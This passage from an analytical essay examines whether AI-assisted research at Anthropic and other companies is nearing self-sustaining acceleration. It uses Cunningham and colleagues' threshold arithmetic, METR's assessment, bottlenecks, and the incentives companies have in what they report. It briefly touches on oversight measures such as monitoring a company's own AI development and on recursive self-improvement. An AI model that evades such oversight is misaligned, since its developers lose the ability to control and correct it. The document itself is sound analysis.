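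Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each been tripling every year, so the ratio is 1. They put ε_{C,A} at about 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch index. The condition then holds if ε_{R,C} is above 1/6.5 (about 0.15), so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With a ratio of 1, research effort must also double to keep progress at the same rate.

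| Extra research effort per index point | Effort after efficiency doubles | Effort needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.47 times | 2 times | Progress slows |
| 20% | 2.27 times | 2 times | Progress speeds up |

The 9% comes from a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If AI's help grew over those 16 points from nothing to the fourfold gain that staff reported, productivity rose by about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could soon reach that threshold.

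This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every part of the training process is counted. If effort still triples, the ratio becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. But the 9% figure is probably much too high. It is based on a doubtful survey and on the assumption that a gain in staff productivity raises research effort equally, although Cunningham and colleagues note that labour is only part of the effort. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research effort is also a third and stays constant, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times. That is 3% per point, below both thresholds.

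By the same arithmetic, the 12-fold gain for staff in the October survey would raise research effort about 2.3 times, which could be consistent with a company whose progress has only doubled.

METR's finding and this conclusion can both be true. Anthropic's staff and computing power grew, and AI can speed up research without creating enough feedback to keep the pace rising by itself. If the feedback is too weak for that, progress would slow once the company stopped adding people and computing power.

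A loop can also pass the threshold and later fall below it, because AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that take equal time, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times faster cuts the total time by 45%, but no further speed-up of that step can cut the total by more than 50%. For example, AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up of one operation cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts", and they list experiments, data and computing power as other possible bottlenecks.

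METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, since its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

### What interested companies can show

A company's own records are good evidence of what it did, such as how much code it merged or how much computing power it used, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without AI. The company also chooses what to measure and when to publish the results.

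Anthropic has reasons to report either faster or slower progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment, and fast progress may attract investors. But its policy ties the threshold to costly steps, such as protecting its models from theft and monitoring its own AI development, which gives it a reason to report a figure just below two. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

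Outside access reduces the problem of trust but covers only one company so far. Comparable figures from several companies would help show whether a trend at Anthropic extends to the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time in late November 2026 and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is less open to interpretation than a staff survey, but it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and not the later stages that produce reasoning models.

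### How little this says about open-ended search

The evidence from AI companies is about AI-assisted research, in which people choose the goals. The published figures do not separate the effects of archives, novelty or generated environments from those of ordinary coding help. A company could double its pace of research by using AI to write code faster, even if no model chose and pursued an unexpected direction.

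The acceleration is also clearest on tasks with a reliable score, the kind on which FunSearch and AlphaEvolve did well. Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress could speed up in such narrow abilities while broader ones lag. The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so it could keep running even if models gained little skill at work that is harder to judge. That would still be self-improvement, but much narrower than the endless range of new abilities that Clune and Stanley hope for.

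The most relevant evidence is about how well AI chooses what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They also cite a study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both the taste and the execution of AI systems acting as researchers. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed at choosing a project, which is harder than choosing the better next step in a project that people have set up. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

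Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that their models produce. To provide evidence about open-ended search, the companies would also have to record whether a person or a model thought of each advance, and whether anyone had been looking for it.
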